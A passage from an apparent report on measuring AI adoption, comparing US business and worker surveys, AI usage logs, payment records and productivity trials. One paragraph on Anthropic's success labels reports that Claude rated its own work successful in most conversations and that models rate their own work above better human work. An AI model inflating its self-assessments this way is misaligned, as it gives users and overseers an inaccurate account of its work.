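These omissions mostly make AI look more useful than it would be in a workplace, but the ban on human help makes it look less useful. Epoch's models had one attempt and no feedback, while a worker using AI can reject a cluttered chart and ask for a simpler one. An AI that fails every task on its own may still save that worker hours, and only trials of people working with AI can measure how many.

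## Surveys that count AI users

Three credible surveys of the United States in late 2025 gave AI adoption rates of about 18%, 41% and 78%. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note from the Federal Reserve, compares them:

| Survey | Who answers | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) | Someone at the firm | Firms that used AI in the last two weeks | 18% |
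| Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) | Workers | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU) | Senior executives | Workers whose firm uses AI, whether or not they do | 78% |

### Counting firms, workers and firms weighted by size

The 78% is an *employment-weighted rate*, which weights each firm by its number of employees. In a hypothetical economy of ten firms, nine have 10 employees each and use no AI. The tenth has 910 employees, 91 of whom use AI.

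- One firm in ten uses AI, so the firm rate is 10%.
- That firm employs 910 of the 1,000 workers, so the employment-weighted rate is 91%.
- Only 91 of the 1,000 workers use AI, so the worker rate is 9.1%.

All three figures are correct, but only the last one says how many people use AI.

In the United States, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms but employ 27% of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56%. Large firms are also more likely to use AI, so weighting firms by employment raises the measured rate of AI use.

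Allen thinks the 60-point gap between the BTOS and the SBU comes mainly from differences in what the surveys count and whom they sample. Weighting alone explains only a small part of it. When Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) weighted the BTOS answers by employment in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the rate rose 14 points, from 18% to 32%.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the questions. The BTOS has one general question about AI use in the last two weeks. The SBU gives executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data processing, and counts a firm as an AI user if it uses any of them. When Allen looks only at firms that generate text with large language models, the SBU's employment-weighted rate falls from 78% to 54%. This is much closer to the 41% of workers in the RPS. The SBU rate should be somewhat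 higher, because it includes every worker at an adopting firm, and not all of them use AI.

The BTOS rate of 32% is harder to reconcile with the RPS. If 41% of workers use AI for their jobs, at least 41% of workers must work at firms where somebody uses it. The BTOS excludes government employees and covers a shorter period, but 35% of workers in the RPS had used AI in the previous week. The people who answer the BTOS probably leave out some of the AI use that workers report.

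### How the BTOS works

The BTOS is the main official source on AI use by American firms. U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes the process:

1. Every year the bureau selects about 1.2 million businesses that have employees. It leaves out farms, public administration, religious organisations and a few other groups.
2. It divides them into six panels of about 200,000 and contacts a different panel every two weeks, so each business hears from it every 12 weeks.
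3. Businesses answer 24 questions online, most of them about the previous two weeks or the next six months. They don't have to take part.
4. The bureau gives extra weight to businesses from groups that responded less often. These groups depend on state, industry and size.

The survey's main strengths are its speed and broad sample, but its main weakness is a low response rate, which Goldschlag puts at 10% to 15% in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*. The survey's weights can't correct for managers' attitudes to technology, so its estimate of AI use will be too high if managers who like AI are more willing to fill in an online survey. The weights also treat all workplaces with 20 or more employees as one size group.

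In late 2025 each survey received about 20,000 responses. With that many, chance can move the estimated national rate by about half a percentage point in either direction. Figures for large firms are much less precise, because only about 440 responses (2%) came from firms with 250 or more employees.

This imprecision has already caused some confusion. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a September 2025 chart by the investment firm Apollo Global Management that appeared to show AI use falling at large companies. In Willison's version of the chart, the rate peaked at around 14% in July and fell to 12% by August. The Census Bureau had replaced its entire sample in mid-July, so the fall may partly reflect a change in which firms were surveyed.

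### The change of November 2025

From 2023 until the autumn of 2025, the BTOS asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 the bureau changed the wording to "in any of its business functions". The share of businesses reporting AI use rose from about 10% to 17%.

Nearly all of the jump came from the new wording. Some of it could be real growth during the six weeks just before the change, when a government shutdown interrupted the survey. But the rate had risen by only 3.9 points over the previous year, and at that pace six weeks would have added less than half a point.

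The old wording missed more AI use in some industries than in others. According to Allen's figures, the rate rose by 7.5 percentage points in manufacturing, from under 5% to about 12%, and by 10.6 points in professional services, from about 23% to 33%. A furniture maker that used AI only to write advertisements could truthfully say it didn't use AI to produce goods. A law firm that drafted contracts with AI was using it to produce a service, so it would have said yes to either question.

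The change also made earlier and later results incomparable, so the BTOS can't directly show how much adoption grew from 2023 to 2026. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that a Census economist who worked on the survey opposed the change for this reason. The new question still measures adoption better, because an employee who uses AI for accounts or recruitment is using it at work.

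### The "Super Intelligence" question

The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order on the government's terminology. The survey now asks whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". A respondent who takes the new term literally might answer no even if the business uses an ordinary chatbot.

The bureau also changed the question's examples from technologies, such as machine learning and voice recognition, to uses, such as forecasting, pricing and marketing. This could raise the rate by reminding people of uses they had forgotten.

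So far the rate has hardly moved since the wording changed. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of Census figures by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives 24.6% for the last survey with the old wording, covering the two weeks to 4 October. The next two surveys gave 24.2% and 25.0%. The first change, a fall of 0.4 points, is too small to distinguish from chance.

Consecutive surveys go to different panels, so it is better to compare each panel with its own answers from 12 weeks earlier. The rate rose 2.4 points (from 21.8% to 24.2%) in the first panel to see the new wording and 2.6 points (from 22.4% to 25.0%) in the next. In the four surveys before the change, 12-week increases ranged from 2.1 to 3.2 points. The new wording therefore had no clear effect, although two surveys can't rule out a small one.

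### The latest rates

Ignoring the change of term, the share of American firms using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026. Firms predicted the first part of this rise quite accurately. Their answers in Bonney and colleagues' data, collected around the turn of the year, implied a rate of 22% within six months, and by late July the rate was 21.8%.

Rates for firms of different sizes come from Willison, who averages six surveys to reduce the noise. The latest average runs to 4 October 2026:

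| Employees | Share of firms that used AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

About 30% of the largest firms were using AI in February. The smallest firms are slightly more likely to use it than those with 5 to 19 employees. Allen notes that young firms, which tend to be small, are active users of AI. An owner with two employees can also start using a chatbot without asking anyone.

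Even 40.7% looks low for firms with hundreds of employees. If a third of workers use AI in a typical week, spreading them evenly across the economy would put at least one user in almost every firm with ten or more employees. Users cluster in certain industries, but probably not enough to explain why only 22% of firms with 10 to 19 employees say they use AI. Many respondents seem to say yes only if the firm as a whole uses AI in some substantial way. Allen suggests the same, because the survey was originally designed to capture significant use.

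AI use varies as much by industry as by firm size. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in early May 2026, the rate was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail, compared with 19.8% nationally.

### What workers report

The RPS is an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Since 2024 it has included questions about generative AI, which usually receive 5,000 to 6,000 responses. It defines generative AI, names products such as ChatGPT, and asks, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

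An online survey could easily overstate the use of an online technology. To check the RPS, its researchers copied many questions from the Current Population Survey, the government's main survey of workers, and compared the results. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two surveys closely agree on hours, earnings and working from home, even though the researchers hadn't selected people based on any of these. The RPS figures for ChatGPT use also match those from a survey that recruits people by postal address and includes people without internet access. This is fairly good evidence that the 41% isn't just a product of surveying people online.

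But the 41% includes people who rarely use AI. In November 2025, 35% of workers had used it at least once in the previous week, and only 12% had used it every day.

The Census Bureau's household survey gives weekly and daily rates of AI use close to the RPS figures from four months earlier. In March 2026, 55% of workers said they had used AI at work for at least one of 11 tasks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). But 30% of those users hadn't used it in the previous week, and only 24% had used it every day. That means about 39% of all workers had used AI in the previous week and 13% had used it daily.

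The two surveys therefore disagree mostly about occasional users. A list of 11 tasks reminds people of the one time they asked a chatbot for ideas, while a general question about using AI "for your job" may not. Questions about the previous week are less ambiguous, so they are a better basis for comparing surveys.

Estimates of daily use vary. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 23% of people used AI daily for work in November 2025, about twice the RPS figure, but its poll was smaller. Allen cites a Gallup survey that found 8% in mid-2025. A reasonable estimate is that roughly one in eight workers used AI daily in late 2025, though this is very uncertain.

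### What executives report

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs the SBU, which asked 1,032 executives about AI in November 2025. Firms with 250 or more employees gave 27% of its responses, compared with 2% in the BTOS, so the SBU is much better for studying the large firms where most people work.

Weighting by employment doesn't make the SBU a count of AI users. Allen considers its rate a good upper limit on how many people have access to AI tools at work. In the invented economy above, 819 of the large firm's 910 employees don't use AI, but the employment-weighted rate includes them all.

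*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) combined the SBU with similar surveys in Britain, Germany and Australia. Of nearly 6,000 executives, 69% said their firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Most reported no effect on employment or productivity so far.

Executives should know more than other staff about which AI systems their firm has bought, but they may know less about how a junior accountant uses a chatbot. They may also have reasons to exaggerate. Allen points out that senior leaders can now feel pressure to present AI use as a sign of efficiency. When chatbots were new, firms worried about security, so executives may have felt pressure to deny using them. A rise in reported AI use could therefore partly reflect executives' greater willingness to say their firms use it.

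### How widely each firm uses AI

Bonney and colleagues also studied depth of use, using extra BTOS questions that the bureau asked all six panels between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%.

The questions covered 15 business functions, such as finance, customer service and human resources. Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52% of adopters), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common.

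In the typical adopting firm, then, most departments don't use AI, or at least the respondent doesn't report that they do. Adoption was much higher among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, where 50% to 60% used AI. But the 57% figure counts every adopter equally, and most firms are small, so it may describe small firms better than large ones.

The survey also asked whether workers used AI for particular tasks. They did in 23% of firms, which employed 41% of workers. Writing and editing was the most common task for generative AI, at 85%, followed by searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%). Workers in 65% of the firms used it for three tasks or fewer.

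Worker use and firm adoption often don't coincide. TinyFish, which sells AI software for the web, reports the overlap from the same study:

| | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| The firm uses AI and workers use it for tasks | 14.4% |
| Only workers use it | 6.8% |
| Only the firm uses it | 2.5% |

Together, these put the share of firms with some AI use at nearly 24%, when the official adoption rate was 18%. In about a third of the firms where workers used AI, the respondent didn't report that the firm used it.

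The same person answered both questions and knew about the AI use, so the 6.8% doesn't measure secret use. Part of the mismatch comes from timing. The question about the firm covers two weeks and the one about workers covers six months, so a worker who last used AI three months before the survey could count only in the second. Firms that use AI without any worker doing so may have automated background systems, such as software that sorts incoming orders.

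Such narrow use could mean that organisations are slow to change, that the models are limited, or both. Trying AI in marketing takes much less effort than redesigning production, and writing advertisements and summaries is also among the things the models do best.

Even a count of functions treats very different uses as equal. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, describes how the accounting firm KPMG bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP and connected it to 200,000 pages of its own records, so the assistant could draw on how KPMG had solved problems in earlier software projects. In a yes-or-no survey, KPMG would count the same as a consultancy that occasionally uses a chatbot to shorten an email. Castellacci proposes recording each AI application separately, along with its purpose and whether the firm bought or built it. This would be far more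 informative, but it would also take respondents much more work, and nine in ten of those surveyed already don't answer the short version.

### Europe and the United States

European firms appear to use AI slightly more than American ones. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, found that 20% of firms with at least 10 employees used AI in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The BTOS rate for American firms was 18% at the end of that year. Within the EU, the rate was 42% in Denmark and 5.2% in Romania.

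Surveys that ask the same question in the United States and Europe find higher AI use in the United States. Bick and colleagues surveyed workers in seven countries in early 2026 and found that 43% of Americans used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% of Europeans. Among the European countries surveyed, Britain had the highest rate, at 36%, and Italy the lowest, at 26%. In 2025, 7% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services, compared with 4% of firms in the EU.

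The apparent European lead comes from how Eurostat asks about AI. It shows firms a list of eight technologies, such as speech and image recognition, and counts a firm as an AI user if it uses any of them for any business purpose. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that only about 21% of the EU firms that use AI use it in production, compared with 35% in marketing and sales. The European adoption rate for any purpose is therefore about five times the rate for production alone.

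The same article uses this European pattern to predict what Eurostat's method would find in America. If 7% of firms use AI in production, the pattern implies that about 34% use it for some purpose. Yet when the BTOS began asking about AI use in any business function, only 17% of firms reported it. Leaving out firms with fewer than 10 employees, as Eurostat does, makes little difference. The researchers think the BTOS still misses many users because it asks one general question instead of listing technologies.

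The list probably matters, but the prediction of 34% may be too high. A European firm that uses AI only for marketing can tick a box for marketing. Before November 2025, an American firm had nowhere else to report such use, so it might have said that it used AI in production. If some firms did, both the 7% and the prediction are too high for this comparison.

Bick and colleagues found that differences in occupation, industry, firm size and demographics account for 55% of the gap in AI use between American and European workers. When they also include whether employers encourage workers to use AI, the factors together account for nearly all of it.

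This supports the view that organisations determine how quickly workers adopt AI, because workers on both continents can use largely the same chatbots. But an employer may start encouraging AI because its staff already use it, so encouragement could be a result of adoption as well as a cause.

Newer national figures show AI adoption growing quickly from very different starting points. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose 17 percentage points in a year, to 55%. Among Finnish firms with at least 100 employees, the share is 83%. The Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026) reports that the share of Latvian firms using AI rose 6.3 points, to 18.5%.

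These increases are almost the same in proportion. Adoption grew by about 45% in Finland and 52% in Latvia, and the BTOS rate grew by about 45% in the year to November 2026. Perhaps better and more familiar tools raise adoption everywhere, while local conditions determine its starting level. Three countries are too few to establish this, and rates can't keep growing by half each year once most firms use AI.

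Some higher European figures cover more than AI. Telecompaper's *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI* reports a Eurobarometer survey in which 42% of small and medium-sized companies used AI or "algorithmic management". Algorithmic management can include scheduling software with no modern AI in it, so the survey doesn't show that adoption has doubled since Eurostat's 20%.

### Use that surveys miss

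In late 2025, 10% to 11% of BTOS respondents said they didn't know whether their firm used AI. The Census Bureau keeps them in the total when it calculates the rate, so in effect they count as non-users. Leaving them out would raise the rate from 18% to about 20%, and counting them all as users would raise it to about 29%. These respondents make the rate uncertain, but they can't account for the gap between the BTOS and the other two surveys.

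Respondents who are wrong about their colleagues' AI use are a bigger problem, because nothing in the data identifies them. An office manager may answer no in good faith while colleagues use ChatGPT on their phones. Early workplace surveys found a good deal of "shadow AI", meaning AI used without the employer's knowledge or approval. Allen doubts that it still explains much of the difference between surveys, since executives now report high rates themselves. That argument works for the SBU but is less convincing for the BTOS, where the share of workers employed by firms that report AI use is smaller than the share of workers who say they use it.

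Workers can also use AI without realizing it. Software companies increasingly build AI into programs that people already use, such as search engines that put an AI summary above the results. Someone who reads the summary may not think of herself as using AI. Bick and colleagues therefore treat their rates as a lower limit. The undercount is likely to grow as more software includes AI.

Goldschlag warns that respondents' understanding of "AI" also shifts as the technology develops, even if the survey question stays the same. In 2023 a firm with an old fraud-detection system might have said that it used AI. Today its manager may think only of chatbots and say no, or may say yes after learning from the news that the old system counts.

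Spending records don't depend on whether people remember using AI or what they count as AI. By that measure, more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The BTOS rate that month was about 24%.

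## Usage logs and payment records

AI companies' logs record what people typed, and payment companies' records show what firms bought. These sources are far more detailed than survey answers, but each covers only one company's customers, who aren't a random sample of workers or firms.

### How the Anthropic Economic Index works

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on what people use Claude for. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) describes the process:

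1. The researchers took a random sample of a million conversations from the Claude app and a million records from the API, which lets firms connect Claude to their own software. Both samples came from one week in November 2025.
2. A Claude model answered set questions about each conversation, such as whether it was for work, so no researcher had to read it.
3. The system matched each conversation to an O*NET task.
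4. The model labelled how the person was using Claude. Two labels count as automation: handing over a task with little back-and-forth, and handing it over and then giving feedback on the results. Three count as augmentation: learning about a subject, working through a task together, and asking Claude to check the user's own work.
5. To protect privacy, the researchers kept only groups with at least 15 conversations and five user accounts.

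In the app, 52% of conversations were augmentation and 45% were automation. Automation had risen from 41% in January 2025 to 49% in August before falling back. About three quarters of API records were automation. But each record is a single request and reply with no link to earlier ones, so some longer exchanges may look like tasks handed over whole.

Each label describes one conversation, and a job involves many. A consultant who asks Claude to translate a paragraph and pastes the translation into her report has automated one small step, but Claude is still an assistant in her job as a whole. Only 46% of the app conversations were for work.

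### How reliable the labels are

Anthropic's researchers compared the model's labels with a person's on a small set of conversations, which they could read because users had sent them in as feedback. For the API, they used internal and artificial examples. Neither set is representative of normal use, and Anthropic claims only that its new measures are "directionally accurate", so differences between groups are more trustworthy than exact percentages. Some outside evidence supports the measures. For example, Claude's estimates of how long software tasks take correlate with the time people actually spent on them.

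The success label needs the most caution. Claude rated its own work successful in 67% of app conversations and 49% of API records, but a conversation usually ends before anyone has used the answer, so a spreadsheet formula that breaks next month's budget can look like a success. Epoch AI also found that models rate their own work above better work by people, which is another reason to doubt the label.

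Matching conversations to O*NET causes a different error, because some tasks on the list are so general that conversations from every kind of job match them. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, cite a comparison by Bick and colleagues in which more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations matched the task of editing written material, although only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that list this task. An engineer who edits an email therefore appears in the data as doing an editor's work. Across tasks, the correlation between measures from chats and from worker surveys was below 0.4.

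Users also choose what to bring to Claude. In the API data, Claude's success rate fell to 50% for tasks that would take a person 3.5 hours. In the app, the corresponding trend line reached 50% at about 19 hours. App users can correct Claude along the way, but they may avoid tasks they expect it to fail. These figures therefore aren't comparable with METR's time horizon, for which the researchers choose the tasks.

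### Effective AI coverage

The simplest way to summarise the logs is to count how many of an occupation's tasks appear in them. By January 2026, people had used AI for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations, up from 36% in Anthropic's earlier work. The new figure pools several reports, so a task that has appeared once stays in the count even if people stop using Claude for it.

This count treats a task that takes five minutes a week the same as one that fills most of the day. *Effective AI coverage* is meant to be the share of a worker's day that Claude can do successfully. For each task in the logs, Anthropic multiplies the task's share of working time by Claude's success rate on it, then adds up the results. Tasks that don't appear in the logs count as zero.

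In this invented example, two occupations have four tasks each. Claude users have tried two tasks from each, so simple coverage is 50% for both.

| Occupation | Task | Share of time | Success rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records clerk | Entering data | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| | Answering queries | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| | Sorting post | 20% | Not in logs | 0% |
| | Filing papers | 10% | Not in logs | 0% |
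| | **Effective coverage** | | | **55%** |
| Laboratory technician | Writing reports | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| | Looking up methods | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| | Running experiments | 60% | Not in logs | 0% |
| | Maintaining equipment | 20% | Not in logs | 0% |
| | **Effective coverage** | | | **15%** |

Real occupations show the same pattern. Only two of data entry workers' nine tasks appear in the logs, but one of them takes up most of their time and Claude usually succeeds at it, so their effective coverage is among the highest. Half of microbiologists' tasks appear in the logs, but their effective coverage is low because they spend most of their time on hands-on laboratory work.

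Radiologists also move up, since Claude has high success rates at their two biggest tasks, interpreting images and writing reports on them. Radiology employment has held up well, which is a good reason not to read effective coverage as a forecast of job losses. Their rise may also reflect questions from patients. More than a third of app conversations are personal, and a patient's question about her own scan could match a radiologist's task.

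Anthropic also uses success rates to revise its estimate of how much AI could raise national productivity. Claude's time savings implied that labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade. Discounting those savings for failures lowers the estimate to 1.2 points with the app data and 1.0 with the API data. If tasks within a job are also hard to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of 0.5, the estimates fall to 0.8 and 0.6.

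The minimum number of conversations required to count a task matters more than any of these adjustments. The researchers counted only tasks with at least 200 of the million conversations, a cut-off they picked because it reproduced their earlier result. Including every task with at least 15 would have raised the original 1.8 points to about 5.

### What the June 2026 edition changed

Earlier editions each sampled a single week. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day, which makes it possible to separate trends from weekly and seasonal variation. Personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, so a sample from that week alone would have overstated how often people usually ask Claude about tax.

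The researchers also began to label what each conversation produced. Work conversations in the chat app and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, most often produced documents and reports (20%), explanations (9%) and draft emails (7%). These labels are closer to a record of output than O*NET tasks are, but the logs still don't show whether anyone used the documents.

A rise in use labeled as automation can come from people switching products, even if they bring the same work to the new one. The typical chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt, even though the requests are similar. A better model explains only part of the difference, because Claude Code users also left more decisions to Claude when both groups were using the same model.

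### ChatGPT inside organisations

Anthropic's index describes conversations but not the users' employers. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) follows individual organisations that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of ChatGPT that an employer pays for and manages. Its authors were all OpenAI employees or paid contractors. The records run from January 2024 to March 2026. The paper links 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations to the senders' job titles. For 973 of those organisations, an automated system also sorted messages into 60 kinds of task. A separate sample links 417 American public companies to their financial accounts.

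The study measures depth of use by messages, weekly active users and output tokens per employee. Output tokens are the short pieces of text that a model produces. These measures can give different results. Suppose two firms each have 1,000 employees and send 5,000 messages a week. In one, 50 people send 100 messages each, and in the other, 500 people send ten each. Both firms send the same number of messages per employee, but the second has ten times as many weekly active users.

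Total output tokens grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Tokens for firms that already had the product in June grew about fourfold, so these firms accounted for roughly half of the increase. A survey that counts adopters would have missed that half.

Growth accelerated in early 2026 for all customers, regardless of when they had adopted AI. If each firm had just needed time to learn, growth should have accelerated earlier for older customers. The cause was more likely something they shared, such as better models or new features, which supports the view that firms use AI more as it becomes more capable. Tokens are an imperfect measure of use, though, because a model that writes longer answers raises the count even if nobody asks it more questions.

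Organisations' own characteristics mattered more for whether they adopted at all. Larger firms were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, though they used it less per employee. The median public company that adopted it had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for those that did not. Companies that had spent more per employee on sales and administration, a rough proxy for investment in how they are organised, were also more likely to adopt. But this link was half as strong, and no longer statistically significant, when Chatterji and colleagues excluded technology and research-heavy industries.

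Within firms, ChatGPT use was spread widely across roles. At the average firm, engineers and other technical staff made up 11% of weekly users and executives 9%. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm. More than half of users wrote documentation or other technical text with ChatGPT in a given week. The study has no count of the employees in each role who don't use ChatGPT, so it can't show which roles are most likely to use it.

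Data on ChatGPT use also excludes other companies' AI. A firm that replaced ChatGPT with Claude would appear to have stopped using AI, and some firms counted as non-adopters may be heavy users of a competing product.

### Observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, a paper that Anthropic published in March, combine Claude's logs with the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. Their measure, *observed exposure*, is the share of a job that AI could speed up and that people already use Claude for at work. They build it in four steps:

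1. They keep only tasks that the 2023 scores rate as possible for a language model, alone or with added software.
2. They count a task as covered if it has enough work-related use in Claude's logs.
3. They give fully automated use full weight and augmentation half weight.
4. They average the results across the occupation, weighting each task by the time it takes.

If people fully automate a task that makes up 40% of a job, use Claude as an assistant for another 30% and don't use it for the rest, observed exposure is 40% plus half of 30%, or 55%. Unlike effective AI coverage, which depends on whether Claude succeeds, observed exposure depends on how much people delegate to it.

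Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, and data entry workers have 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, are in occupations that score zero. Computer and mathematical occupations as a group have an observed exposure of 33%, although AI could speed up 94% of their work according to the 2023 scores.

The gap between 33% and 94% may have causes other than slow adoption. Some of the tasks may be beyond today's models in practice, and people may do others with ChatGPT or specialised software. Authorising drug refills for pharmacies, for example, is fully exposed according to the 2023 scores. Massenkoff and McCrory found no sign of it in Claude's logs, and legal restrictions could explain this as easily as the model's limits.

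Anthropic later surveyed about 9,700 Claude users, who reported that AI could do more of their work than observed exposure implies. The respondents were frequent users, about 30% of them in computer and mathematical jobs, and few workers do every task on their occupation's list. Their higher estimates may therefore be accurate for their own work but too high for others in the same occupations.

As a check, the paper compares observed exposure with the US government's employment forecasts. Forecast growth from 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of exposure, while the 2023 scores alone show no such relationship. This is modest support, since the forecasts are also expert judgements.

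### Whose use the logs record

The number of conversations an occupation has in one platform's logs depends on both how much the occupation uses AI and what share of that use happens on the platform. Suppose there are equal numbers of accountants and architects, and each group has 100,000 conversations with AI a month. If accountants have half of theirs with Claude and architects have a twentieth, Claude's logs will contain 50,000 conversations from accountants and 5,000 from architects, a tenfold gap even though the two groups use AI equally.

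Yin and Ogut found large imbalances of this kind in the data. Computer and mathematical workers are 3.4% of American employees, but their tasks account for 32% of conversations in the Claude app and 52% of API use. Food preparation workers are 8.8% of employees, but their tasks account for only 0.7% of conversations. Across 22 broad groups, the ratio of conversations to employment varies by a factor of 72. More data from the same platform wouldn't correct the imbalance, because they would come from the same unrepresentative users.

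Their correction divides each occupation's score by the ratio between its share of conversations and its share of employment. For the accountants and architects, this removes the false gap. The effect on published results is large:

- In Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison with official forecasts, a typical (one standard deviation) increase in exposure went with 0.70 percentage points less job growth over the decade. After the correction, it went with 0.38 points less.
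- In a comparison of employment before and after ChatGPT's release, using 13.1 million survey records, the same increase in exposure went with 0.14 points lower employment. The correction reduced this to 0.01 points, too small to distinguish from zero.
- With data from Microsoft's Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce, the employment estimate fell less, from 0.19 to 0.11 points.

The correction can also remove real differences. If accountants did use AI ten times as much as architects, and both groups used only Claude, the logs would look the same as if accountants were merely over-represented on Claude, and the correction would erase the gap. Survey evidence suggests this is a practical problem, since workers in occupations that are over-represented on the platforms also tend to report more AI use. The correction also favours large occupations, moving customer service representatives,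 office clerks and cashiers to the top of the ranking in place of statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries. Yin and Ogut treat the corrected and uncorrected estimates as two ends of a range, which is more defensible than choosing either.

Their strongest evidence comes from changing only the source of the logs. Exposure scores from the Claude app implied that AI had reduced employment, while scores from Claude's API implied a small, statistically insignificant increase. In the official forecasts, greater exposure was associated with 1.50 points less job growth using Copilot data and 1.74 points more using ChatGPT data. The Copilot and ChatGPT measures are cruder than observed exposure, but if the sign of the result depends on the vendor, the scores can't be measuring a fixed feature of an occupation. A study that relies on one company's logs should at least show that its conclusion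 holds with another company's logs.

### Payments for AI

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, can see purchases from every AI vendor. Its AI Index counts a firm as an adopter if it pays for an AI product or service in a given month. Ramp identifies these purchases from the merchant's name and the items on receipts and bills. By this measure, 55.9% of firms were adopters in September 2026, up 12.1 percentage points in a year (Ramp, 2026). The Census Bureau's rate that month was about 24%.

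The 55.9% covers only Ramp's customers, who number more than 85,000 and differ from American businesses in general. Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026) calls them more "tech-forward". Many start-ups use Ramp, and in March 80% of its customers with venture capital paid for AI, compared with 50.4% of all its customers, according to Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026). Start-ups can't explain the whole gap between Ramp's customers and American businesses in general, however. Even if they made up a fifth of Ramp's customers, the rate among the rest would have been 43%.

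Differences in industry can't explain the gap either. Half of Ramp's retailers paid for AI in September, while only about 14% of retailers told the Census Bureau in May that they used it. Retailers that choose Ramp are probably unusually keen on new software, and many firms that pay for AI probably don't report it in surveys. The payment data can't show how much each contributes to the gap.

Payment records also miss some AI use. Ramp doesn't count free tools or employees' personal accounts, and the St. Louis Fed notes that AI features built into other software are missed too. A firm whose staff all use a free chatbot would count as a non-adopter, as would one that gets AI only through office software it already buys. True adoption among firms like Ramp's customers is therefore probably higher than 55.9%, though the rate among all American firms could still be much lower.

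The index is more useful for tracking changes over time, but its sample has also changed. It covered just over 30,000 businesses when Ramp (2025) launched it. If the newer customers are more typical firms, the index understates how quickly adoption has grown among the original customers.

Because Ramp knows how much each firm pays, it can also measure how heavily firms use AI. In September, the median firm that paid for AI spent $15.70 per employee. Among the top 1% of paying firms, the median was $9,567.53 per employee, about 600 times as much.

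Spending is only a rough guide to how much work AI does, because prices change. In the four weeks to 23 October, the number of tokens bought by firms that use Ramp's tool for tracking AI costs rose by 37.1%, while their spending on tokens rose by only 8.9%.

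## Experiments and output records

Usage logs and payment records show that people use AI, but not that they get more done with it. The most direct test is to give AI to a random half of a group and compare what each half produces. Random assignment matters because people who choose to take up a new tool are often busier or keener to begin with. Researchers have run trials like this since 2023. They have also studied output records, mostly in software, where code repositories log every change a developer makes.

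### The first trials

Early studies found large gains. In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,200 customer-support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, though not at random. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and newer staff gained the most. Acemoglu's 27% saving comes from these two studies. Three field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company covered nearly 4,900 developers, some of whom got GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as they typed. Developers with Copilot completed about 26% more tasks, with a wide margin of error.

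### METR's trial with experienced developers

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) found that tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI. METR recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

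The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had done so by 20%. On a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, they took 119 minutes with it but thought they had taken 80. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction in time, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

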